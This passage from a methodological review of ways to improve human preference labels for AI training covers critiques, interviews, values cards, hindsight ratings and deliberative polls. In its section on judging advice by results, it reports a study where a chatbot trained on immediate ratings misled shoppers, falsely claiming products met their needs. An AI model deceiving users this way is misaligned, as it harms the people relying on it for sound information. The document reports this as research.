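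Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the system's output in ten experiments. Raters who saw its explanation, confidence and verdict relied on it too much, following it even when it was wrong. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the system was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. With this kind of help for the 280 hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. If the AI verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same, raters must have judged about 85 percent of the hard ones correctly.

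As raters improved with practice, quotations stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards a verdict began to make their judgments worse. A display that tests well with new annotators could therefore be making their labels worse a year later.

Earlier work on fact-checking found similar results. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared showing people retrieved passages, explanations from ChatGPT that included its verdict, and explanations for both sides. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, passages avoided over-reliance, while two-sided explanations reduced it but made people more likely to ignore the model when it was right.

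*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) suggests that people still struggle to catch a model's mistakes when it offers two possible answers. The researchers selected questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. But GPT-5-mini alone scored about 37.7 percent, so the assisted people beat it by less than one question.

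Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The model got fewer than two in five questions right, but those questions accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. If annotators improve only where the model is right, the developer could get much the same benefit by using the model's verdicts.

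All these tasks had right answers. For factual questions, the results suggest showing annotators quotations without the AI's verdict. They offer less guidance on judging tone or whether a chatbot should take sides.

### Over-reliance, anchoring and blind spots

Critiques can improve annotators' judgments on average even when annotators show *over-reliance*, which is accepting a model's claim when it is wrong. To detect this, a developer has to separate cases where the critique was right from cases where it was wrong, as Xu and colleagues did with suggested answers. If annotators move towards the better answer after true critiques and towards the worse answer after false ones, they are mostly copying. Annotators who checked carefully would change their judgments a lot after true critiques and very little after false ones.

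*Anchoring* is harder to detect because it doesn't require anyone to accept a false claim. An annotator might reject half the complaints in a harsh critique and still rate the answer lower than they would have without reading it. To measure this, a developer can describe the same faults in mild and severe language and randomly assign each annotator one version. Any consistent difference in the labels then comes from the wording.

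Ratings may also bunch together when everyone sees the same critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial using a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected after its reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a rating. Four new people read the critique, consulted the paper itself if they wished, and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

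Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four people near the borderline. This is plausible, since only two of them consulted the paper and both gave it a 5. But four ratings of one paper are very little evidence. The original reviewers were different people who had written full reviews, and they gave their final ratings after the authors had replied to criticism. Wang and colleagues also chose this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Because of regression to the mean, another four reviewers would probably disagree less even without a critique.

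If each new person had a 70 percent chance of giving a 5 or a 6 without seeing the critique, all four would do so 24 percent of the time. If the chance were 50 percent, all four would do so 6 percent of the time. The actual chance is unknown because the trial had no group that rated the paper without the critique. The trial is a useful example of what to look for, but it doesn't show that a shared critique caused the agreement.

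If the same pattern appeared in a larger experiment, it would make a dataset look more reliable than it is. When the errors of $n$ annotators have an average correlation of $\rho$, their ratings carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. With four annotators and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.6 ratings. A developer can look for this by having the model write several critiques of each output and assigning them at random. If annotators who saw the same critique agree much more than annotators who saw different ones, some of their agreement comes from the critique.

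Finally, annotators may look for faults only in the places the critique mentions. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts added comments less often than they removed them, so faults missing from a draft could easily stay missing. McAleese and colleagues found that training also taught CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted. Saunders and colleagues found that, on summaries, their models could often recognise that an answer was poor without being able to name the fault.

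A model can also direct attention to the wrong question. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on a reading test but did not improve it on three sets of tasks about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation rather than whether the AI system in it was being deceptive.

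A developer can test for blind spots by planting a fault in an output and making sure the critique doesn't mention it. Suppose 40 percent of annotators notice the fault without a critique, but only 25 percent notice it when a critique lists other faults. The critique has then drawn attention away from a fault that some annotators would otherwise have found. Overall agreement wouldn't reveal this, and might even rise.

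### Setting up critiques for the blood-pressure example

In the blood-pressure example, annotators should generally give their first label before they see a critique. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which making an initial decision reduced people's over-reliance on AI advice. Collecting a label first also lets the developer measure gross change. The developer can have a smaller group read the critique first to see how much giving an initial answer makes people reluctant to change it.

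People who see a model's opinions after forming their own don't always copy them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked an annotator to label 40 public comments on an American food-assistance rule, then revise the labels after seeing those of four language models. The revisions often introduced ideas that none of the models had suggested. The study had only one annotator, and without a control that asked for revisions without showing the models' labels, we can't tell which changes would have happened anyway. But developers could adapt the researchers' way of sorting the revisions by asking for a short reason with both labels and recording whether the second reason is unchanged, comes from the critique, or is new. If almost no reasons are new, annotators may be considering only the points the model raised.

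The developer also has to decide whether to criticise one answer or both. A critique of A alone would suggest that A is the worse answer before the annotator had checked anything. Criticising both is fairer, but asking for the same number of faults in each creates a false balance. A critic might list these:

| Answer A, warm but unsound | Answer B, sound but cold |
|---|---|
| Treats feeling well as a reason to stop the drug | Doesn't acknowledge the user's good news |
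| Suggests stopping before the user has spoken to the prescriber | Doesn't mention side effects |
| | Gives no source |

One answer may have more faults while the other's faults are much more serious. The critic should therefore be free to list a different number of faults for each answer, or none. Annotators can mark each criticism as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and then rate how much the fault matters. The interface should randomise which answer's critique comes first. It should also merge repeated complaints, because otherwise one problem could fill half the list.

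The critic needs to support the first complaint about A with evidence that an annotator can check. Quoting a medical authority who says that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms would do this without telling the annotator which answer to choose. Unlike annotators who can use search and language models, these annotators see only what the critic selected. A link to the full page lets them check whether the quotation leaves out something important.

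The model's confidence (e.g. "94% confident") should normally be hidden from annotators, because it suggests how much to trust the critique before they have checked it. Jain and colleagues found that displays with the model's confidence and verdict encouraged over-reliance. Developers can still use confidence to choose which pairs to send to people, but this works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues' system met this condition fairly well, but Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

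Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting a few false critiques. One about B might claim that people can usually tell when their blood pressure is high because they get headaches. If annotators mark 90 percent of true critiques as correct but also 80 percent of false ones, they are barely checking. If they accept only 15 percent of the false ones, most are checking or already know the fact. With 100 judgments of planted critiques, the margin of error on the acceptance rate for false critiques is at most about ten percentage points.

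The false critiques should resemble mistakes the critic makes, since absurd claims would make the annotators look more careful than they are. A pharmacist can collect examples by reviewing a sample of the critic's output. The developer should warn annotators that some critiques contain errors, correct the planted errors afterwards and keep the affected labels out of the training data. Otherwise, a false medical claim could affect both the annotator and the model.

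The results also show how accurate the critic has to be. Suppose that true critiques move 14 percent of annotators towards the better answer, as in the invented trial described earlier, and that false critiques move 7 percent towards the worse one. If a share $p$ of critiques is true, the average effect is an improvement when

$$14p > 7(1-p)$$

so the critic has to be right more than a third of the time. If annotators copied true and false critiques equally, it would have to be right more than half the time.

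A critic above this threshold can still be unsafe if its mistakes are consistent. Scattered mistakes push labels in different directions and partly cancel out. But a critic that wrongly objects every time an answer mentions side effects would push thousands of labels the same way, and the reward model would learn to penalise such answers. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones. The developer should therefore group false critiques by type as well as counting them, and repeat the planted checks as annotators gain experience.

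In the assisted-dying example, a model can point out that an answer misstates the law or misquotes the user. But "this answer avoids the question" and "this answer tries to influence the user" are the positions the annotator is supposed to judge, so presenting either as a fault would build the developer's preference into the task. Saunders and colleagues doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal for subjective questions on which annotators' preferences differ. The developer can limit the critic to errors that supporters of both answers would accept, or show the strongest objection to each answer. If the labels still change, the developer can also show annotators a mirrored critique, an equally polished case for the opposite choice, to help estimate how much of the change was due to persuasion.

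## Interviewing annotators and asking what they endorse later

Fact sheets and critiques give annotators something new to consider, while an interviewer asks for the reasons they already have. In the assisted-dying example, an annotator who has to explain why they prefer the chatbot that states its view may notice that they based their choice on their opinion of the law. A developer can also ask an annotator days later whether they stand by their choice, perhaps after the annotator has seen how some advice turned out.

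An interview can't supply facts the annotator lacks. In the blood-pressure example, an annotator might sincerely explain that they chose A because patients need encouragement, but even if the interviewer recorded that reason perfectly, the data would still favour the unsound answer. Interviews are more useful when people know the relevant facts but haven't worked out or said what matters to them.

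### Turning a conversation into a personal reward model

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method from the University of Waterloo, builds a reward model for each person from a conversation with them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes two tests of it. In one, people watched short clips of a computer-controlled farmer collecting apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They judged whether the farmer behaved "respectfully" towards its neighbours.

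The procedure starts by choosing clips that differ from one another. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the method, describes converting over 1,000 clips into arrays of numbers, grouping similar clips into clusters, and taking the clip nearest the centre of each cluster. For each chosen clip, the person says whether the farmer was respectful and explains why in one to three sentences.

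A language model then reads the explanations, along with the clips in text form, and guesses what the person is basing their judgments on. In one example from Blair and colleagues, it suggests that the person cares whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, and offers two other things they could consider, whether the farmer picks up garbage and whether it steals apples. The person says whether the guess is right and whether the alternatives matter. Anyone whose view has changed can judge the same clips again.

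The reward model is a language model too. Its prompt contains the whole conversation, a description of the game, and a new clip. From this it produces a probability $p_1$ that the person would call the farmer respectful and a probability $p_0$ that they would not. Its uncertainty about the clip is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The person explains the most uncertain clip, and this explanation goes into the prompt as well. In the full method, the process repeats until no clip exceeds a set level of uncertainty, but the studies allowed only one round. The final model gives a clip a reward of 1 if $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$, and 0 otherwise. Only the person's own words in the prompt make the model personal.

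A developer could put pairs of chatbot answers in place of the clips, though the researchers leave tests on language-model outputs to future work.

### When the conversation helped

Twenty-one people took part in the farming study, and nine took part in a second study about whether a self-driving car should swerve in an unavoidable accident. All came from the researchers' university. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers checked how well different models predicted 20 of these labels.

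| | Respectful farming | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Similar reward model without the reflective part | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label all 50 cases | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

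The farming figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The conversation was most useful where people meant different things by the same word. The farming participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set, so pooling their labels produced a model no better than chance. Pooled labels worked well in the car study, where eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties.

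In the car study, 30 plain labels also predicted participants' other choices 14 points better than an 18-minute conversation did. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels take about seven minutes. A developer who only wants to predict an annotator's choices should test whether more labels would be enough before paying for interviews.

It isn't clear how much of the gain over the non-reflective model came from reflection. According to Blair and colleagues, the comparison model received only what people had written before the reflective exchange, so it would also have lacked the clip chosen for uncertainty, which people explained afterwards. The later paper says the comparison model did use such clips. If the earlier description is right, part of the gain may come from the extra example, which could matter because the models had only about four per person.

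The accuracy figures also don't show whether the conversation changed anyone's judgment, because participants labelled the 50 cases only afterwards. In interviews, some said the suggested alternatives had led them to revise their idea of respect. But only seven of the 21 farming participants, and one of the nine in the car study, reconsidered their original examples. If someone adopted a suggestion about garbage and then labelled the test clips accordingly, the conversational model had an advantage because its prompt contained the suggestion.

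### From a slogan to a value

Moral Graph Elicitation also begins with an interview, but combines the results into guidance for a shared AI system. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value as something people look for in a choice and care about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open, which is just a practical requirement, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value.

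They recruited 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants then told an interviewer based on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

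People often start with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer is instructed to ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so, and what they or that person paid attention to at the time. It turns the answers into a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can correct. Ninety-seven percent of participants got a card.

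GPT-4 then writes stories about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that they really wanted a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more reliable way to get it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. The researchers call a value wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old value or balances it with something else that matters. When most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The trial produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for improving on another highly ranked value.

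The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value ended up in a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also asked similar samples of 300 people to vote on short statements on Polis, an online platform for finding agreement, and these people rated the process less favourably on every comparable question. But people can feel well represented after an attentive conversation even if its written record is wrong.

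One published transcript shows how this could happen. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl shouldn't have one. The interviewer eventually produced a card titled "Religious Adherence," under which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When the participant still refused, the interviewer asked them to consider only their own conversations with ChatGPT. They answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the interviewer thanked them for submitting the card.

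Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a case of getting past ideology to a personal value. But the participant's words suggest that the card left out a condition they cared about and attributed to them a tolerance they had explicitly rejected. The interviewer's reassurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a system that many people use.

The stories can also sway participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might have this effect. A developer can test for it by having the model write a story for each direction of a change and randomly assigning each participant to read one. If 70 percent think that moving from discipline to curiosity makes someone wiser, but 65 percent think the same about moving from curiosity to discipline, participants are mostly responding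 to the story they read.

Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't trained a model on the graph when they published these results. They suggest having annotators rate how well each output follows the highest-ranked card for the situation. In Coyne's terms, the interviewed participants would then hold authority, and the annotators would only extend the participants' judgment to new cases. Slowing down the participants would make sense, since an error in one card could affect thousands of labels.

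### Judging advice by its results

Annotators can also reflect after seeing what happens to someone who follows an answer. The value a user sees in an answer at first, and the value they would see in hindsight, can be written as

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

This simplifies the argument in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Here, $s$ is the outcome, $U(s)$ is how good it is for the user, $b$ is what the user expects after reading the answer, and $P$ is what a separate simulation predicts. A chatbot can raise the first value by raising the user's expectations, but it can't raise the second this way unless the simulation takes the chatbot's claims as true.

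Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it. A suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the shopper is 90 percent sure that the chatbot is right, the immediate value is 0.8 and the hindsight value is −1.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small shopping chatbot, using a larger language model as both the shopper and the annotator. For one version, the larger model judged the conversations immediately. For the other, it judged them after being told whether the simulated purchase met the shopper's needs. They then randomly assigned 200 people to use one chatbot or the other. The participants decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any item they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item.

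| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value was 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the item lacked what they needed, and otherwise up to 1, with a lower score if a cheaper item would have met their needs. Immediate ratings were similar for a chatbot that misled people and one that helped them, but later ratings differed by more than a point. Both groups gave two ratings, and the average barely changed in one group, so being asked twice doesn't explain why it fell in the other.

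These results are good evidence that judgments change when people learn how things turned out. They are weaker evidence about collecting such judgments from annotators, because a language model supplied all the training preferences. Outcomes in the shopping task were also certain, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

Medical outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose that following answer A in the blood-pressure example seriously harms five users in 100, and that each annotator sees one simulated outcome. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A after a harmless outcome and 5 percent prefer it after a harmful one, A still gets 57 percent of the labels, because a preference label doesn't show how much worse the rare outcome was. A developer could instead show every annotator the range of outcomes, such as what happened to 100 similar users who followed each answer. Someone with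 medical knowledge would have to check the numbers, as with a fact sheet.

### Asking again in daily life

A developer who waits for real consequences doesn't need to simulate them but must find out when they occur. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes detecting them with BITE, a browser extension. When someone uses a chatbot for one of nine kinds of task, such as shopping or planning a trip, the extension prompts them to rate the conversation. It then looks for a later email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and uses many of the same words. When it finds one, it shows the original conversation and asks for a new rating. It also asks permission to share the person's browsing history from the time between the two ratings. Unless they agree, that history stays on their computer.

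The researchers tried this with eight people for two weeks. They recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

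The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change ($p$ = 0.045) among the five qualities tested. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result. There was no control in which people were simply asked again, so some high first ratings may have fallen by chance. Taking part may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

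The trial shows that people can use the extension in daily life and that the extension can collect paired ratings. It didn't test whether the later ratings were more accurate, or whether training on them would improve a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that an email is only a rough sign that someone acted on the advice, and that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious all along.

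### Wording an endorsement question

An endorsement is a person's later statement that they stand by a judgment, or by the process that produced it. A single question such as "Are you happy with your answer?" combines several things that a developer would want to know separately:

| What the developer wants to know | Possible wording | What a negative answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person stand by the choice? | "Last week you chose B. Would you choose B or A today, or are you unsure?" | The label no longer records their view |
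| Do they stand by how they reached it? | "Did anything about the way you decided make you trust your choice less?" | Haste, confusion or pressure may have affected the label |
| Would they want an AI system to act on it? | "Should a chatbot follow your choice when it answers other people, only when it answers you, or neither?" | The preference is personal, or isn't a suitable rule for a chatbot |

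For the second question, the negative answer is "yes," so the developer should ask what went wrong.

One person's answers to these questions can differ. An annotator may feel that a critique was pushy but still think B is better. Another may regard the briefing as fair but change their mind after talking to a friend. In the assisted-dying example, someone may enjoy arguing with an opinionated chatbot but not want one to argue with millions of voters. The participant in the values-card transcript would probably have answered the third question with a condition, and a card that recorded it would have been more accurate. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the best values for an AI system may differ from those for a person, such as a therapist, in the same situation.

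None of these studies compared different wordings, so a developer should test the questions on a small group. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether the values they had submitted expressed what they cared about, which makes agreement the easy answer. Asking whether someone would rate a conversation *differently* now, as in the paper's description of BITE, may suggest that they should. It's safer to ask whether they would rate it the same or differently. The shopping study also let buyers return the item, which demands more of them than agreeing does. The nearest equivalent for preference labels is to offer to remove a label from the training data without reducing the annotator's pay.

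The right delay depends on what the developer expects to happen in the meantime. A few days should be enough for a first reaction to fade, though people may still remember their choice. The result of following a recipe may be clear the same evening. But stopping blood-pressure tablets may cause no noticeable harm for years, so a user's satisfaction a month later is very weak evidence that the advice was sound. Expert review or a simulation is more useful in such cases. After any delay, the annotator should see the full question and both answers again.

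### Defended choices and suggested reasons

People may endorse a choice just because the question reminds them that it is theirs, as the experiment with secretly swapped answers suggested. The developer can first ask for a fresh choice without showing the old one, then show the old one and ask the endorsement questions. Randomly assigning people to see or not see their old choice would measure the reminder's effect directly. If 85 percent of those who see it endorse it, but only 70 percent of the others make the same choice again, the reminder accounts for about 15 points. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many labels still match people's views.

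An interviewer model can also suggest reasons and then record them as the person's own. The developer can check for this by randomly varying the suggestions. Suppose 40 percent of farming participants mention garbage when the model suggests it, and 10 percent mention it otherwise. The suggestion may have reminded people of something they care about, or they may just have been agreeable. As with critiques, asking them to label new clips later, without the suggestion, would help distinguish the two.

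Developers can make the record more trustworthy by having the interviewer ask open questions before suggesting anything, and by marking which reasons came from the person and which from the model. The person should also see a few cases where the written summary implies a particular choice, because it is easier to agree with a well-written paragraph than with what it implies. For example, if a summary of an interview about assisted dying implies that a chatbot must never mention its own view, even when a user asks for it three times, the person may realise that the summary is too strict.

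### People who don't come back

Endorsements come only from people who answer the later question. They may have more free time, need the money more, or have liked the task better than those who don't answer, and any of these differences could be related to their judgments. In the BITE trial, 111 of the 182 conversations had no second rating. Some of these ratings were never requested, because the extension prompted users again only when it found a matching email. This adds another bias, since someone who ignored bad advice would have no booking or purchase to trigger the question.

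Suppose that 400 of 1,000 annotators return, and 80 percent of them, or 320, stand by their earlier choice. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32 percent, if everyone who didn't return would have rejected their choice, to 92 percent, if they all would have stood by it. It is probably well inside that range, but the developer can't tell where from these data.

The developer can narrow the range by telling annotators about the follow-up at the start, paying for it separately, and keeping it short. Comparing the first labels of people who returned with those of people who didn't also helps, but the two groups may have changed their minds at different rates even if their first labels match. A better check is to pick a random 100 of the 600 missing annotators and offer them considerably more money to answer. If 80 of them answer, and 60 percent of those 80 stand by their original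 choice, the estimated share of all 1,000 annotators who stand by theirs falls from 80 to about 68 percent.

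## Having annotators deliberate in groups

An interviewer draws out reasons that an annotator already has. In a group, annotators also hear the reasons of people who disagree with them, and they can ask about anything a fact sheet left out. In the assisted-dying example, someone who likes chatbots to give opinions may hear from someone who is caring for a dying parent and wouldn't want a chatbot's opinion at such a time.

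Groups also pressure their members. Annotators may follow the most confident speaker or keep quiet because everyone else seems to agree. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to let people hear each other's reasons with as little of this pressure as possible.

### The deliberative poll, step by step

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain the purpose of most of these steps:

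| Step | What happens | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Pollsters recruit people at random from the public | Only people with strong opinions taking part |
| First survey | Participants answer before they see any material | Having no baseline from which to measure change |
| Vetted briefing | Advisers who disagree with one another check the arguments for and against each proposal | A one-sided supply of arguments |
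| Moderated small groups | Organisers assign people to groups at random, and a moderator raises arguments the group has missed | Like-minded groups, and a few people doing all the talking |
| Questions to competing experts | Each group agrees on questions for a panel with opposing views | Factual errors that nobody in the group can correct, or one expert's slant |
| Second survey | Participants answer the same questions again in private | Pressure to side with the group |
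| Control group | Other people answer both surveys with nothing in between | Mistaking chance, or the week's news, for an effect of the discussion |

Unlike jurors, the participants don't have to reach a joint decision. This suits preference data because each person still gives an individual answer, so the developer can count how many people changed their answers as well as the net change across the group.

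Stanford University also runs these polls online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes video rooms of 5 to 12 people with an automated moderator. Speakers join a visible queue and get up to 45 seconds each, and the group votes to move on when it has said enough.

The discussion is the expensive part, and whether the briefing alone would be enough probably depends on the question. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies in which people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions. But in the estate-tax experiment, a single slide changed many opinions without any discussion. A developer can test this by giving one group only the briefing.

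### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three finished. They met in groups of about 13 and alternated 90-minute discussions with 90-minute expert sessions. They rated 47 proposals before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people rated the same proposals twice without discussing them.

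Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans had initially chosen opposite ends of the scale. The table gives average ratings for some of them:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
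| Keep protections for people brought to the country illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

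Some of these shifts were large. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though sometimes both moved in the same direction. On the minimum wage, for example, both parties became less favourable, and the gap narrowed because Democrats moved further.

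The researchers selected proposals with many extreme first answers, so some of this change could be regression to the mean. But the control group's answers hardly changed. Compared with that group, the parties converged significantly on 20 of the 26 proposals. That count includes the trade agreement, where the gap didn't narrow significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

Ten months later, most of the change had gone. In Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the researchers combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

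| | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The small differences that remained seem to disappear when compared with changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't undermine the poll as a form of consultation, because the poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants' memories fade, and they return to their usual friends and news.

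This is a fair reply if people went back to their old answers because they forgot the arguments. But they may have changed their answers in Dallas partly because they had spent three days with likeable people who disagreed with them, and changed back once that influence wore off. In that case, the later answers may be closer to what they think. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. A developer could show participants the main arguments again a few months later and ask whether they still stand by their second answer.

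One difference remained a year after the weekend, when participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points and the control group preferred him by 4. The researchers attribute this to a rise in political engagement. However, the control group was somewhat more conservative from the start, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. The researchers tried to adjust for these differences, but some of the gap may be due to who agreed to go to Dallas.

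### Who agrees with whom afterwards

Averages hide whether individuals reconsidered or everyone simply shifted in the same direction. Goyal and colleagues examined this in three large online polls. Two of these were Meta's Community Forums, one in 2022 on safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 on generative AI. The researchers ranked participants by their answer to each question before and after deliberation and compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if nobody changes place and about 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first. It can be converted into something easier to picture:

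$$\text{share of pairs of people who swap order} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

Two people swap order if the one who was more in favour before is less in favour afterwards.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Pairs that swapped order, on the median question | 37.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
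| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 7.3% → 3.3% | 9.4% → 7.6% | 9.2% → 5.9% | 8.3% → 8.2% |

When participants were ranked by their answers to a question, their order changed more after deliberation than in control groups that answered twice without discussion. This was true of 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, which is consistent evidence that participants' answers don't just shift in parallel. But the share of pairs of participants who swapped order was only two to three percentage points higher with deliberation, and nearly a third or more of pairs swapped in the control groups.

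Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered. But people may instead have shifted with the rest of their room. If everyone in one room moves up by two points and everyone in another moves down by two, many people will swap places with members of the other room, even though the order within each room stays the same. More reordering also isn't necessarily better, because careless second answers would increase it too.

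The third poll suggests that the group in which people deliberate may affect their opinions. In 116 groups, 617 participants recruited with the help of 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political and economic reforms. The researchers had a language model classify 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). A group whose average statement scored half a point higher ended up about 0.8 points more favourable to the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for the group's initial opinions. The pattern was weaker but still clear among people who said nothing about the proposal.

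The link was stronger in rooms where speakers gave more justification, but not in rooms where they raised more new points. "Justification" here meant including examples or anecdotes, which can persuade people without being good evidence. The poll also had no control group. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion, so the results don't prove that the statements caused the change.

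### Polls about how AI should behave

Meta's 2023 forum is one of the largest deliberative polls on AI behaviour. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They considered how generative AI should engage with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the views of chatbot users and non-users moved closer together. Part of this convergence probably comes from answering twice. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions became less spread out on 40 of the 44 questions among deliberators, but on nearly all of them in the control group too. The groups differed more clearly in large reductions, with variance falling by more than 10 percent on 20 questions among deliberators and on only six in the control group.

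Meta's next forum was about how proactive and human-like AI agents should be. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a booking. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated about consent, transparency and human-like behaviour, and another 1,033 served as controls.

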